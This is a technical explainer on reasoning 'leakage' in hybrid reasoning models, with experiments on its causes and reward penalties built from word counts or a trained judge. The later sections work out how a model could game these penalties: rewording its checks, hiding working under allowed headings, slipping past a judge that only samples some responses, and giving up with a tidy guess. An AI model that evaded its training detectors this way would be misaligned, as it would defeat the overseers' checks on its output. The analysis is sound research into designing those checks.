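The third detector uses a hybrid reasoning model as its own yardstick. Zhu and colleagues take a finished response and run it through the original model, meaning the model before their reinforcement learning, under two prompts. One puts the question in thinking mode, with the thinking section just opened. The other ends with the empty think block. The model doesn't write anything new. The software only records how probable the model finds each token of the existing response under each prompt. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, averaged over all the tokens:

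$$\mathrm{score}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{P_{\text{think}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{direct}}(y_t)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response $y$. $P_{\text{think}}(y_t)$ and $P_{\text{direct}}(y_t)$ are the probabilities that the original model gives to token $t$, given the tokens before it, under the thinking and the non-thinking prompt. The score is the average difference between the two log-probabilities, measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. A positive score means that the original model gives the text a higher probability as part of a thinking section than as a direct answer. In Qwen3-8B, thinking text and non-thinking answers differ by about 0.08 nats per token. That is a shift of about 8% in relative probability for a typical token, which is too small to notice in any one word but adds up to 80 nats over 1,000 tokens.

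Raw scores are hard to interpret, so Zhu and colleagues convert them into a "think win rate". This is the chance that a randomly chosen response scores higher than a randomly chosen non-thinking response from the original model, with ties counting as half. Suppose four of the original model's non-thinking responses score −0.05, −0.03, −0.02 and 0.01, and three responses from a trained model score −0.04, 0.00 and 0.02. The trained model's responses win one, three and four of their comparisons, or 8 out of 12, so the think win rate is 67%. The original model's non-thinking responses get 50% by construction, and its thinking text gets 100%. One trained model reached 94%, which means that its answers usually resemble thinking text more than the original model's answers do, not that 94% of them leak.

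The score needs no word list and can detect deliberation in any phrasing. But it also responds to other differences between the two modes, such as tone or layout, so a casual answer that contains no deliberation could score high. Because the score averages over the whole response, one leaked sentence in a long polished answer barely changes it. The score separates thinking text from ordinary answers perfectly, but this shows only that it can distinguish the extremes.

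The first token can distort the score of a very short answer. Zhu and colleagues found that the two prompts' predictions diverge by 17 to 20 nats at the first token, but by only 0.02 to 0.03 nats per token after that. In a 25-token answer that opens the way a thinking section does, a 17-nat difference at the first token would add 0.68 to the score, more than eight times the usual gap between the modes. This hardly affected the mathematics answers in their experiments, which ran to thousands of tokens, but it could dominate the scores of a shop chatbot's short answers.

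The method also requires token probabilities from the original model, which outsiders can't fully get for most commercial products. As defined, it covers only non-thinking mode, so the formula doesn't account for a final answer that follows a full thinking section.

### One reply under all three detectors

The leaked reply about the £240 coat contains three phrases from Zhu and colleagues' list of reflection words: "Wait", "No," and "Let me check". The reply is 376 characters long, so the rate is 8.0 reflection words per 1,000 characters. It also leaks several times under PatternEval's definition, because it includes a private decision about the staff discount, retracted prices and a narrated check.

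Suppose the reply is 125 tokens long and its log-probabilities sum to −140 under the thinking prompt and −150 under the non-thinking one. The likelihood score is the difference of 10 divided by 125, or +0.08. If nine out of ten of the original model's non-thinking responses score lower, the reply's win rate is 90%.

The table adds three replies. One is the leaked reply with its three cue phrases removed, so "No, £180" becomes "£180". Another is the cleaned version. The last is a new reply: "The coat actually costs £162 today. Alternatively, wait until Friday, when a bigger discount starts." The likelihood scores are invented to illustrate plausible results, and the judge's verdicts follow from PatternEval's written rules.

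| Reply | Reflection words | Per 1,000 characters | Judge | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked | 3 | 8.0 | Leak | +0.08 |
| Leaked, without the cue phrases | 0 | 0 | Leak | +0.06 |
| Cleaned | 0 | 0 | Clean | −0.10 |
| Advice to wait until Friday | 3 | 30.0 | Clean | −0.05 |

The helpful advice about Friday scores as badly as the leaked reply on word count, and nearly four times worse on density. The edited reply passes, even though it still gives the customer two wrong prices and mentions the staff discount. A model trained against the word list alone could earn full reward by learning to write replies like the edited one.

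## Finding out why training makes a model leak

If working a problem out in writing makes a correct answer more likely, and training rewards only correct answers, then training will encourage the model to write out its working wherever it can. In thinking mode it can do this in the thinking section, but in non-thinking mode it has only the final answer.

Suppose half of a model's answers to a question include working-out, and 60% of those are right, compared with 40% of the rest. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.5. Answers with working-out average 0.1 above that and the others 0.1 below, so training makes working-out more common. This pressure would disappear if both kinds of answer were right equally often, so it should be weak on easy questions and after a thinking section that has already found the answer.

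Writing out reasoning in the answer can make a model much more accurate. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six Qwen, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google models with thinking off or at its lowest setting. A judge found at least one explicit step of inference in 5% of answers to yes-or-no questions, 46% for multiple-choice questions and 99.7% for open-ended mathematics questions. These aren't leakage rates, because the judge also counted polished explanations. When the team made four of the models begin with the final answer, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on the yes-or-no questions and by 51 points on the open-ended ones, though the scoring ignored any later correction.

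### Training Qwen3 with thinking switched off

The extra working-out that this incentive encourages could come from the model learning new ways to solve problems, or from it starting to use its thinking mode in answers that are supposed to do without it. Zhu and colleagues tried to distinguish these by training Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using GRPO and always in non-thinking mode. Each training step used 256 problems and rewarded only correctness. They then tested the models on 90 AIME competition problems, with two answers per problem and a limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer.

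The 8B model's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43, and the smaller models improved too. All three also came to resemble their own thinking mode.

| Measured in non-thinking mode, before → after training | 8B | 4B | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 2,700 → 7,200 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,500 → 4,700 |
| Reflection words per answer | 1.3 → 13.0 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.2 → 3.3 |
| Think win rate | 50% → 94% | 50% → 86% | 50% → 84% |
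| Activation shift towards thinking mode | 0 → 0.56 | 0 → 0.40 | 0 → 0.21 |

Longer responses alone don't explain the extra reflection words, since the rate of these words in the 8B model rose from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000 tokens. The trained models still used far fewer reflection words than the originals did in thinking mode, where responses averaged 16,000 to 18,000 tokens and 120 to 130 reflection words.

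The last row of the table concerns activations, the numbers that a network passes from one layer to the next. As with the think win rate, Zhu and colleagues ran the same text through the original model under both prompts. They call the average difference in activations the think direction. They then measured how far training had moved the model along this direction, where 0 is no movement and 1 is the whole gap between the modes. The 8B model moved just over half the way. An equally large part of its change (0.58 on the same scale) was in other directions, so training didn't only revive the thinking mode.

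### Amplifying, swapping and tracing the change

A new problem-solving skill could happen to look like thinking, so the resemblance doesn't prove where the accuracy came from. Zhu and colleagues therefore intervened on the models directly.

They began with the weights, the learned numbers that define a model. If the original weights are $W_0$ and training changed them by $\Delta W$, then $W_0 + c\,\Delta W$ is a model with $c$ times that change. They built such models from the 8B update without further training and ran them in non-thinking mode.

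| Scaling factor $c$ | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Reflection words per answer | Answers with a closing think tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.17 | 2,700 | 1.3 | 0% |
| 1 (trained model) | 0.43 | 7,700 | 15.8 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 10,500 | 29.7 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 14,200 | 60.0 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 19,200 | 120.5 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 28,400 | 464.5 | 41% |

The closing tags are the most informative result. The amplified models began writing the tag that closes a thinking section, without having opened one. The prompt had already closed the thinking section, the reward did not depend on the tag, and the original model never wrote it in 1,260 non-thinking answers. Across all the scaled models, 443 answers contained the tag, each exactly once, typically 91% of the way through, compared with 92% in real thinking mode. The text after the tag most often began with "To solve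 the problem, we are given", the same words as a final answer in thinking mode.

Accuracy approached the original model's thinking-mode score of 0.74 but never passed it, as expected if training mostly revived an existing ability. At the highest factors, most answers ran out of tokens before finishing, and accuracy collapsed. The team chose the factors using the same 90 problems, so the peak of 0.72 is probably a slight overestimate.

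Zhu and colleagues next swapped activations between the original 8B model and the trained one. For each layer, they picked eight directions that separate the two modes, using only the original model and 128 training prompts. One direction was the average difference between the modes, and the other seven captured the largest remaining variation in that difference. One model then wrote an answer while the other processed the same tokens. At every token, and in every layer but the last, they replaced the writing model's activations with the other model's, only along that layer's eight directions.

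Each version of the experiment produced 180 answers. As controls, the team repeated the swap with the eight directions in which activations vary most overall and with eight random directions.

| Directions swapped | Correct answers by the trained model, using the original's values | Correct answers by the original model, using the trained one's values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 34 |
| Eight that separate the modes | 44 | 54 |
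| Eight with the most variation | 65 | 44 |
| Eight random | 75 | 38 |

Training had added 40 correct answers, and the swap removed 30 of them, or 75%. It also cut the average answer from 7,000 tokens to 4,200 and reflection words from 13.0 to 3.9. The reverse swap gave the original model half of the gain, but this result is less convincing because the control with the most variation gave it a quarter of the gain, only ten answers fewer. Swapping the average difference alone removed 22% of the gain, so no single "thinking switch" explains the result.

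Finally, the team looked for the parts of the network that carry the change. Attention heads let a model use earlier tokens when it processes a later one. The two prompts differ only in the empty think block, so the block can affect the answer only through these heads. About 90% of heads gave almost no attention to the block. The team then blocked attention to it in the 5% of heads that attended to it most, and the original 8B model's activations moved 0.78 of the way to thinking mode. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads moved the activations 0.03 of the way.

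Training worked through the same heads. Zhu and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time in the original model with the same head's output from the trained model. A single head in layer 18 reproduced 44% of the total activation shift, and it was among the 0.2% of heads that attended most to the empty block. The most influential head reproduced 37% of the shift in the 4B model and 54% in the 1.7B model. These tests used existing text rather than new answers, so they show how the internal shift travels but not how much accuracy depends on each head. Most likely, the empty block works as an instruction not to think, and training weakened its effect.

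### Why GRPO favours text that resembles thinking

To find where the pressure to leak comes from, Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 256 training questions from the original 8B model. They divided the answers into groups of five, calculated each answer's advantage, and scored how closely it resembled thinking.

Correct answers to hard questions get the largest advantages, and they also looked the most like thinking. When only one answer in a group was correct, it had a higher thinking score than a typical answer 57.8% of the time, against 40.5% for correct answers in groups with four correct answers. But this pattern alone can't move the model far toward leaking, because the wrong answers to hard questions also looked more like thinking, and the penalties in a group always add up to as much as the bonuses.

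A smaller difference remains within each group of answers to the same question. Correct answers resembled thinking more than wrong ones did, by 5.9 percentage points in groups with one correct answer and by 1.6 to 2.5 points in the rest. Each update therefore slightly favours thinking-like text, and training involves many updates.

The team checked this by taking a single training step from the original model. The step moved the activations 0.0075 of the way towards thinking mode. A step using only the rewards for correct answers moved them 0.0072, and one using only the penalties for wrong answers moved them 0.0057. These two figures don't sum to 0.0075 because every test took a step of the same size. When the team shuffled the advantages within each group, the activations moved 0.0022 in the opposite direction, so the effect depends on which answers earn the reward.

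Penalties may cause leaks by making other kinds of answers more likely. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), training that only penalises wrong answers shifts probability towards alternatives the model already favours. In a hybrid reasoning model, those alternatives could include answers written in the style of its thinking section.

### Other models and other tasks

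Zhu and colleagues studied one model family, on mathematics, in non-thinking mode. They didn't label answers for leakage as a reader would see it, so much of the added text may be ordinary derivation rather than leakage. Their closest measure of leakage is the count of reflection words.

*Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) found the same effect in MiniCPM4.1-8B as well as in two Qwen3 models, again on competition mathematics with thinking off. The effect also appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and after self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher. Shifting the untrained models' activations towards thinking mode reproduced 92–110% of the best trained version's accuracy gain, and reversing the shift in nine trained versions removed 42–79% of their gains.

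They also compared two parts of the models' thinking-mode output, the deliberation and the clean solution that follows it. Training moved the non-thinking activations strongly towards the deliberation (an effect size of 3.15) and hardly at all towards the clean solution (0.02). So the models were acquiring the habits of deliberation, which fits with leakage better than with a general improvement in answering.

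Some of the deliberating style may be unnecessary. When Zhu and colleagues pushed the original 8B model halfway towards thinking mode, it used about as many reflection words as the trained model (12.4 per answer), but its accuracy was only 0.29, compared with the trained model's 0.43. A model can therefore use this many reflection words without matching the trained model's accuracy, though this result doesn't show whether it could match that accuracy with fewer.

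*Teaching a language model to stop thinking out loud* (Giga, 2026) gives evidence from outside mathematics. Giga runs customer-service assistants on a model called GLM-5.2, with thinking off to keep replies fast. In about 1% of conversations, the assistant's reply included text such as "The user is asking for a representative for the first time." When Giga replayed situations that tended to cause leaks, the model leaked in 15 of 29 replays with thinking off and in none of 36 with thinking on.

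Giga then filled the empty think block with a fixed sentence stating that the model had already worked out what to do. In a small test on company policy questions, leaks fell from 3 in 10 to none. But when the model had to classify an unusual voicemail message, it still narrated in 2 of 30 samples and garbled its tool commands in 3. Letting the model actually think prevented both problems. Some leaks therefore seem to be habit, and others seem to occur because the task requires reasoning and the model has nowhere else to do it.

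### Leaks that follow a thinking section

The incentive should be much weaker when a model has already thought, which fits the far lower leakage rates that PatternEval found with thinking on. There is little evidence about what causes the remaining leaks.

A model might close its thinking section before it has finished reasoning. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When to Continue Thinking*, imitated this by telling models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that they had finished thinking when they hadn't started. The models reasoned anyway in 42.6% of answers on AIME 2024 but only 9.4% on MATH500, a much easier set. Discarding those answers lowered the share of AIME problems that a model solved at least once in 256 attempts from 73.3% to 46.7%, though having fewer attempts would lower that share somewhat anyway.

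Training strengthened this pattern. Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct answers and penalised length only once the model was accurate enough on a question. After training, the models resumed reasoning in about 81% of AIME answers and fewer than 3% of answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. We would expect this difference from the incentive, but a model that has done no thinking is only a rough substitute for one that stopped thinking too early.

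Limits on thinking length are a closer test because they interrupt a real thinking section. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a model that lets users set a budget of thinking tokens. Once the model reaches the budget, the software inserts the closing tag at the next line break, or after 500 more tokens if no line break comes first. In an early version, the final answers grew longer to "compensate" for the lost thinking. At short budgets, many responses also contained another closing tag, which suggests that the model had continued as though its thinking section were still open. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes the same symptom in models told to skip thinking.

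NVIDIA fixed both problems by training on examples that cut the reasoning off after 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but kept the original final answer. It also trained its next generation of models to answer from partial reasoning (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025). NVIDIA measured answer length and stray tags rather than leakage, so some of the extra text could have been useful explanation. Even so, this is the best available evidence that interrupting a thinking section causes reasoning to appear in the answer.

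A limit on the whole output usually leads to missing answers rather than leaks. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven small reasoning models 32,000 tokens for thinking and answer together. On several of the harder combinations of model and test, more than half of the responses ran out of tokens during the thinking section, so the user got no answer. In 94% of these failures, the model was repeating itself in a loop. Leakage requires the thinking section to close, so developers should check which kind of limit they have set before concluding that it causes leaks.

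Models may also leak because they copied the habit from training examples. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one model on 80,000 examples each. On MATH500 with thinking off, a copy trained only on direct answers wrote no reflection words, while a copy trained on a mixture of direct answers and responses with thinking wrote 64,622. This kind of fine-tuning rewards imitation rather than correctness, so an incentive to answer correctly can't explain the difference. However, the copy trained on the mixture wrote only one reflection word on the harder AIME 2024 problems, and the study doesn't explain why.

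The order of the training examples matters too. With 20,000 examples, teaching the model thinking mode first and adding direct answers later shortened its non-thinking MATH500 answers to 870 tokens, from 2,214 when both kinds were mixed from the start. But Wang and colleagues report in *Path-Lock Expert* that even the team's best recipe left some leakage. Giga similarly suspects that GLM-5.2 leaks because examples with thinking dominated its training. Liu and Honavar found that, at equal accuracy, supervised fine-tuning moved the Qwen3 models more than twice as far towards thinking mode as GRPO did.

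Imitation is a plausible explanation for leaks after a complete thinking section. If the final answers in the training examples sometimes contain "wait", a model trained on them will probably write it too, and a reward for correctness alone does little to remove a habit that doesn't make answers wrong. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on the original examples and another on the same examples with leaked reasoning removed from the final answers, leaving the thinking sections unchanged. No one seems to have published that comparison.

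## Designing a reward penalty from counted words or judged responses

If a reward for correctness encourages a model to leak, a developer can lower the reward for responses that leak. Two teams published such penalties in 2026. JetBrains counted reflection words when it trained Mellum2, and PatternEval trained a judge to find leaks. Both penalised answers written without a thinking section, so their results don't cover answers that follow one.

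### Counting words in Mellum2

JetBrains released Mellum2 in May 2026 as two models. The Thinking model reasons in a thinking section before it answers, and the Instruct model answers directly. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) report in *Mellum 2* that they removed all reasoning from the Instruct model's fine-tuning examples, but the model still began to reason at length in its answers during an early reinforcement learning run. In one rollout, on a problem about counting divisors, the model writes "wait" five times within a few lines and, after one of them, proposes to "check online".

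The Instruct model has no thinking mode, so it can't have leaked by slipping from one mode into another, as the Qwen3 models did in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. It may have picked up the style earlier, from the long reasoning traces in its base model's training data.

To reduce leaked reasoning, the team counted words and phrases such as "wait", "actually", "hmm" and "let me think" in each correct response and multiplied the reward by a three-tier factor below 1 that shrinks as the count rises. The penalty doesn't apply to tasks where such words belong in the output, and the Thinking model can still use them on mathematics and reasoning problems.

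Kojic and colleagues don't publish the three factors, the counts that separate the tiers or the full word list, so nobody can reproduce the penalty exactly. As an invented example, suppose the factor were 0.95 for up to three reflection words, 0.85 for four to eight and 0.7 for more. A correct response with two "waits" would earn 0.95, and one with ten would earn 0.7.

Reflection words per mathematics rollout fell from 7.3 to 0.6, partly because responses got shorter. At the old rate of 0.75 reflection words per 1,000 characters, shortening alone would have cut the count to 2.1. The change in wording lowered the rate to 0.21, which accounts for the rest of the drop.

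The penalty may well have caused the shortening too, since a model that drops a page of second thoughts also drops the "waits" in it. The shortening is an improvement only if the lost text contained no working that the answer needed, which can't be determined from word counts.

### The earlier penalty that Mellum2 follows

JetBrains modelled its penalty on ARLCP, short for Adaptive Reflection and Length Coordinated Penalty. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, designed ARLCP to make thinking shorter and cheaper, not to stop leakage. Their models reason in a thinking section before they answer, and the method counts reflection words across the whole response. The reward is

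$$r = C\,\big(1 - \alpha_1 f(R) - \alpha_2 f(L)\big)$$

Here $C$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, $R$ is the number of reflection words and $L$ is the length in tokens. The function $f$ takes the number of standard deviations a response is above or below the average of the other correct responses and converts it to a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average response.

The weight $\alpha_1$ on reflection words is 0.05 for a response with up to 40 of them, 0.10 for 41 to 80, and 0.15 for more than 80. The weight $\alpha_2$ on length is $0.2 - \alpha_1$, so a correct response receives a reward between 0.8 and 1. For example, a correct response of average length with 100 reflection words, one standard deviation above the average, has an $f(R)$ of 0.73, an $f(L)$ of 0.5 and a reward of about 0.87.

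ARLCP compares responses with each other, so the correct responses with the most reflection words earn less even when all the correct ones contain few. Mellum2's tiers depend on the count itself, so a model can reach the mildest tier and stay there.

Across five mathematics benchmarks, ARLCP shortened the responses of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 53.1% and raised its accuracy by 5.8 percentage points. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 35.0% and 2.7 points. A penalty on length alone shortened the smaller model's responses by 58.1% but raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, so penalising reflection words seems to have removed less of the useful text than penalising length did. But these models kept their thinking sections throughout, so the gains don't show that a model answering without a thinking section can leave out its working without losing accuracy.

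In the one pair of responses that Yu, Gao and colleagues print, the count of reflection words also exaggerates the change in style. The count falls from 115 to 8, a factor of 14, but the response shrinks from 9,713 tokens to 1,479, so the rate per 1,000 tokens falls by only about half, from 11.8 to 5.4.

JetBrains presumably lowered the tier limits. Yu, Gao and colleagues chose limits of 40 and 80 after finding that their models averaged up to 120 reflection words per problem. A typical unpenalised Mellum2 rollout has 7.3 reflection words, which would put it well inside the mildest tier under those limits.

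### Training a judge for PatternRL

Wang and colleagues, who built the PatternEval benchmark, published a penalty called PatternRL in July 2026. It uses a judge to look for the benchmark's four faults: leakage, repetition, contradiction and reasoning that doesn't support its conclusion. Because reinforcement learning requires so many judgements, the team trained a dedicated reward model, PatternRM, to make them quickly.

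They started with 60,000 responses from existing collections and 30,000 new samples from three models. Kimi-K2.6, Seed-2.0-Pro and Qwen3.5-397B each labelled all 90,000 for the four faults. The team kept the 52,344 responses where all three agreed on every fault, repeated 5,234 of them to balance the mixture, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to predict the labels. PatternRM labels responses without reasoning first, which takes less compute and was slightly more accurate on the responses that people had labelled (an average F1 of 71.3%, against 70.2% with reasoning).

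Keeping only unanimous labels makes the training data cleaner, but it also removes the borderline cases, about 42% of the pool. A model penalised for leaking is likely to drift towards borderline wording, which is the least represented in PatternRM's training data.

During training, a verifier gives each response a score $s$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. PatternRM then checks a random 60% of responses. The reward is

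$$r = \mathrm{clip}\Big(s - z\,\min\big(0.1,\ \textstyle\sum_k w_k b_k\big),\ 0,\ 1\Big)$$

The value of $z$ is 1 if PatternRM checks the response and 0 otherwise, and $b_k$ is 1 if PatternRM finds fault $k$. The weight $w_k$ is 0.05 for leakage and for repetition, and 0.02 for contradiction and for unsupported reasoning. The total deduction is capped at 0.1, so a third fault does not increase the deduction for a response that both leaks and repeats itself. Clipping keeps the reward between 0 and 1. A wrong response therefore gets 0 regardless of its faults, and a correct one gets at least 0.9.

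Checking only some of the responses saves a lot of computation. The team sampled eight responses per prompt, and if its batch size of 128 refers to prompts, PatternRM made about 614 checks per step and roughly 370,000 over the longer training run.

### What the judged penalty achieved

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL-Instruct, a model that reads images, on 44,200 questions about mathematics, logic and documents. The smaller model trained for 600 steps and the larger for 400. For comparison, they trained a copy of each with the correctness reward alone, then tested all the models on PatternEval without a thinking section.

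| Share of answers with the fault | Before training | Correctness reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage, 4B | 25.80% | 33.83% | 24.51% |
| Leakage, 8B | 23.44% | 31.50% | 17.23% |
| Repetition, 4B | 33.00% | 43.77% | 18.84% |
| Repetition, 8B | 25.34% | 36.27% | 15.24% |

Training on correctness alone raised leakage by about eight points in both models. This is more direct evidence of the problem than Zhu and colleagues' reflection-word counts.

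With the penalty, leakage ended up 9.3 points lower than with correctness-only training at 4B and 14.3 points lower at 8B. At 4B, the penalty did little more than cancel the increase from correctness-only training. Leakage differed from its level before training by only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance on 2,415 questions. At 8B, leakage fell clearly below its level before training. The team reports only one run of each kind, so the difference between the two sizes may not be reliable.

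Repetition has the same weight in the reward as leakage but fell much further. Repeating a conclusion rarely helps a model reach it, so the model can stop without losing accuracy, whereas leaked working sometimes leads to the right answer. Differences in how well PatternRM detects the two faults could also explain the result. The remaining faults were most common where working is most useful. In the penalised 4B model, 50.1% of answers to knowledge and reasoning questions still had at least one of the four faults, compared with 17.4% of answers about text and charts.

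Seed-2.0-Pro helped label PatternRM's training data and also judged the final answers. If the models learned wording that both PatternRM and Seed-2.0-Pro overlook, measured leakage would fall even though the answers still contained leaked reasoning. A separate judge that played no part in training, or a sample of answers labelled by people, would show whether that happened.

The penalty also lowered accuracy on ten other benchmarks by 1.9 points for the 4B model and 0.7 points for the 8B model, compared with correctness-only training.

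### When leaking still pays

PatternRL's penalty is small, so a model needs to gain only a little accuracy for leaking to remain worthwhile. A simple calculation based on the published settings illustrates this, though the calculation does not come from Wang and colleagues.

PatternRM checks 60% of responses and deducts 0.05 for a leak. If it catches every leak it checks, leaking costs a correct response 0.03 on average. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ when it writes cleanly and $q$ when it leaks. Clean answers earn $p$ on average and leaking answers earn $0.97q$, so leaking pays when

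$$q > \frac{p}{0.97}$$

If clean answers are right 50% of the time, leaking increases the expected reward despite the penalty once it raises accuracy above about 51.5%. The next table gives this break-even point for other starting accuracies and for two alternative penalties.

| Accuracy of clean answers | 0.03 off correct responses | 0.03 off all responses | 0.10 off correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
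| 10% | 10.3% | 13% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 51.5% | 53% | 55.6% |
| 90% | 92.8% | 93% | 100% |

In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, training raised the 8B model's accuracy from 17% to 43% as its answers came to resemble thinking. If clean answers were 17% accurate and answers resembling thinking were 43% accurate, a penalty would have to remove about 60% of the reward for correct answers of the second kind to make the average rewards equal. That is 20 times PatternRL's average deduction.

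By this calculation, a penalty of 0.03 mainly discourages leaks that don't help the model reach the answer and leaves most useful ones alone. That suits a developer who wants to cut redundant text. A developer who wants no leakage at all would need a much larger penalty, and the model would then sometimes get more reward for a clean answer that is less likely to be right.

### How normalisation changes the size of a penalty

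Average reward doesn't fully capture the penalty's effect, because GRPO converts rewards into advantages within each group. In a second illustrative calculation, also not from the paper, PatternRM detects four leaks in a group of eight correct responses. The leaking responses earn 0.95 and the clean ones 1.00.

The mean is 0.975, so each reward lies 0.025 from it, and the standard deviation is also 0.025.

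| | Leaking responses | Clean responses |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage, divided by the standard deviation | −1 | +1 |
| Advantage, not divided | −0.025 | +0.025 |

(These figures use the standard deviation of the eight rewards themselves. The sample version, which Zhu and colleagues use, gives −0.94 and +0.94.)

Division makes the penalty 40 times stronger, so a leak again counts as much as a wrong answer would in a mixed group. The size of the deduction doesn't matter here, since a deduction of 0.01 would produce the same −1 and +1.

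The reverse happens when a hard question produces only one correct response. If that response leaks, the group has one reward of 0.95 and seven of 0. With division, the correct response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as with no penalty, because multiplying every reward in a group by the same number doesn't change the normalised result. Zhu and colleagues found that rare successes like this one looked the most like thinking. A penalty on correct responses therefore has no effect in the groups that reinforce leaking most strongly, unless the developer leaves out the division, and even then it only lowers the advantage from 0.875 to 0.83.

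Some of this may be desirable, since leaked reasoning is least useful on easy questions. But a developer who tunes the weight by considering average reward will misjudge what the penalty does.

ARLCP provides some evidence that normalisation matters in practice. Yu, Gao and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with GRPO and with a leave-one-out method, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group without dividing by the standard deviation. Leave-one-out raised accuracy by 5.81 points and shortened responses by 53.1%, while GRPO shortened responses by 65.2% but lowered accuracy by 2.71 points. An exaggerated penalty would produce this pattern, though the two methods may differ in other ways that matter.

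Mellum2 also uses leave-one-out advantages without the division, so a penalty can sharply reduce reflection words without that amplification. Kojic and colleagues discard groups in which every response has the same reward. If they apply this filter after the penalty, a group of correct responses stays in training whenever its members fall into different tiers, and the model learns only about style from it. Wang and colleagues say they use GRPO, but their list of settings doesn't show whether they kept the division.

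PatternRM's random checks also add noise. A leaking response that the check misses gets the same reward as a clean one, so training may reinforce it when every response in the group is correct. The noise should average out over many groups, but it makes learning less efficient.

### Multiplying, subtracting and penalising wrong answers

The three penalties differ in several ways:

| | ARLCP | Mellum2 | PatternRL |
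|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Shorter thinking | No reasoning in direct answers | Fewer faults in direct answers |
| Detector | 13 words and phrases | A partly published word list | A trained judge |
| Effect on a correct response | Loses up to 0.2 | Reward multiplied by an unpublished factor | Loses up to 0.1 |
| Effect on a wrong response | None | None | None |
| Strength | Graded against other correct responses | Three tiers | 0.05 for any leak |

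Multiplying the reward by a penalty factor is often equivalent to subtracting a fixed penalty. If a correct response scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, multiplying by 0.95 gives the same rewards as subtracting 0.05 and clipping at zero.

Multiplying the reward and subtracting from it give different results when the verifier gives partial credit, as JetBrains does on some coding tasks by scoring the share of tests that the code passes. If a program passes 40% of its tests, multiplying by 0.95 leaves a reward of 0.38, while subtracting 0.05 leaves 0.35. The subtraction removes an eighth of the reward from a program that may have been hard to write. Multiplication removes 5% from every penalised response, so it seems the better choice for tasks with partial credit.

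Multiplying the reward by a penalty factor can encourage leaking if wrong answers score −1, as they do in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. A factor of 0.95 changes −1 to −0.95, so a wrong answer would score higher if it leaked. A model could exploit this on questions it usually gets wrong. The developer can prevent this by applying the factor only to correct responses or by subtracting a penalty instead.

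All three designs penalise only correct responses. This gives any correct answer a higher reward than any wrong one, but it leaves leaks in wrong answers unpenalised, so the penalty hardly ever applies on questions that the model nearly always fails. Users still see those wrong answers, which tend to be longer and have more faults.

Penalising leaks in wrong answers as well as correct ones would raise the break-even point, especially on hard questions. If clean answers are right 10% of the time and the deduction is 0.03, leaking has to add three percentage points of accuracy to break even, compared with 0.3 if only correct answers are penalised. But a group in which every answer is wrong would then also produce a training signal, favouring the answers without leaks. Dividing by the standard deviation makes that signal as strong as the signal for correctness in other groups. A model could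 learn to give up early on hard questions and present a tidy guess, which readers may find more convincing than a messy one.

### Words, judges and rewording

With a word list, a developer can see exactly why a response lost reward, but a model can avoid the penalty by dropping the listed words, as in the edited reply about the coat. Synonyms are less likely to get past a judge, but a model can learn to barely satisfy the judge's written rules. The table applies ARLCP's word list and PatternEval's rules to four invented lines from a shop's chatbot.

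| Line in the answer | Listed words | Verdict under PatternEval's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, let me check. 25% of 240 is 60. | 2 | Leak |
| Hang on, I need to look at that again. 25% of 240 is 60. | 0 | Leak |
| Step 3: Confirmation. 25% of 240 is 60. | 0 | Clean |
| Your refund is on its way, but check your statement on Friday. | 2 | Clean |

The word list misses the second line and both detectors miss the third, although all three calculations serve the same purpose. The fourth line is a false alarm. ARLCP's list includes "but", "however" and "check", which may be reasonable for thousands of words of mathematical thinking, but in final answers it would penalise useful qualifications and instructions.

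A model might respond to a word-count penalty by rewording its checks. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, prevented several reasoning models from writing 17 reflection words. In one example, Qwen3-32B still noticed and discarded a false solution to an equation, then checked its answer by substituting it into both original equations. This happened in the thinking section and without training against the words, but a word-count penalty would reward the same change in a model's answers.

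Building such a list also takes care. Wang, Feng and colleagues searched the vocabulary for entries containing any of their words and had to remove accidental matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". Their list includes "now" and "any", so a reward that counted substrings would penalise "know" and "company".

PatternEval's rules leave subtler gaps. They allow headings such as "Analysis", so a model could keep all its working and put it under headings. If the analysis doesn't support the conclusion, the judge should label it unsupported reasoning, but the penalty for that is 0.02 instead of 0.05. The rules also allow a short elimination of alternatives, so a model could present its false starts as options it considered and rejected.

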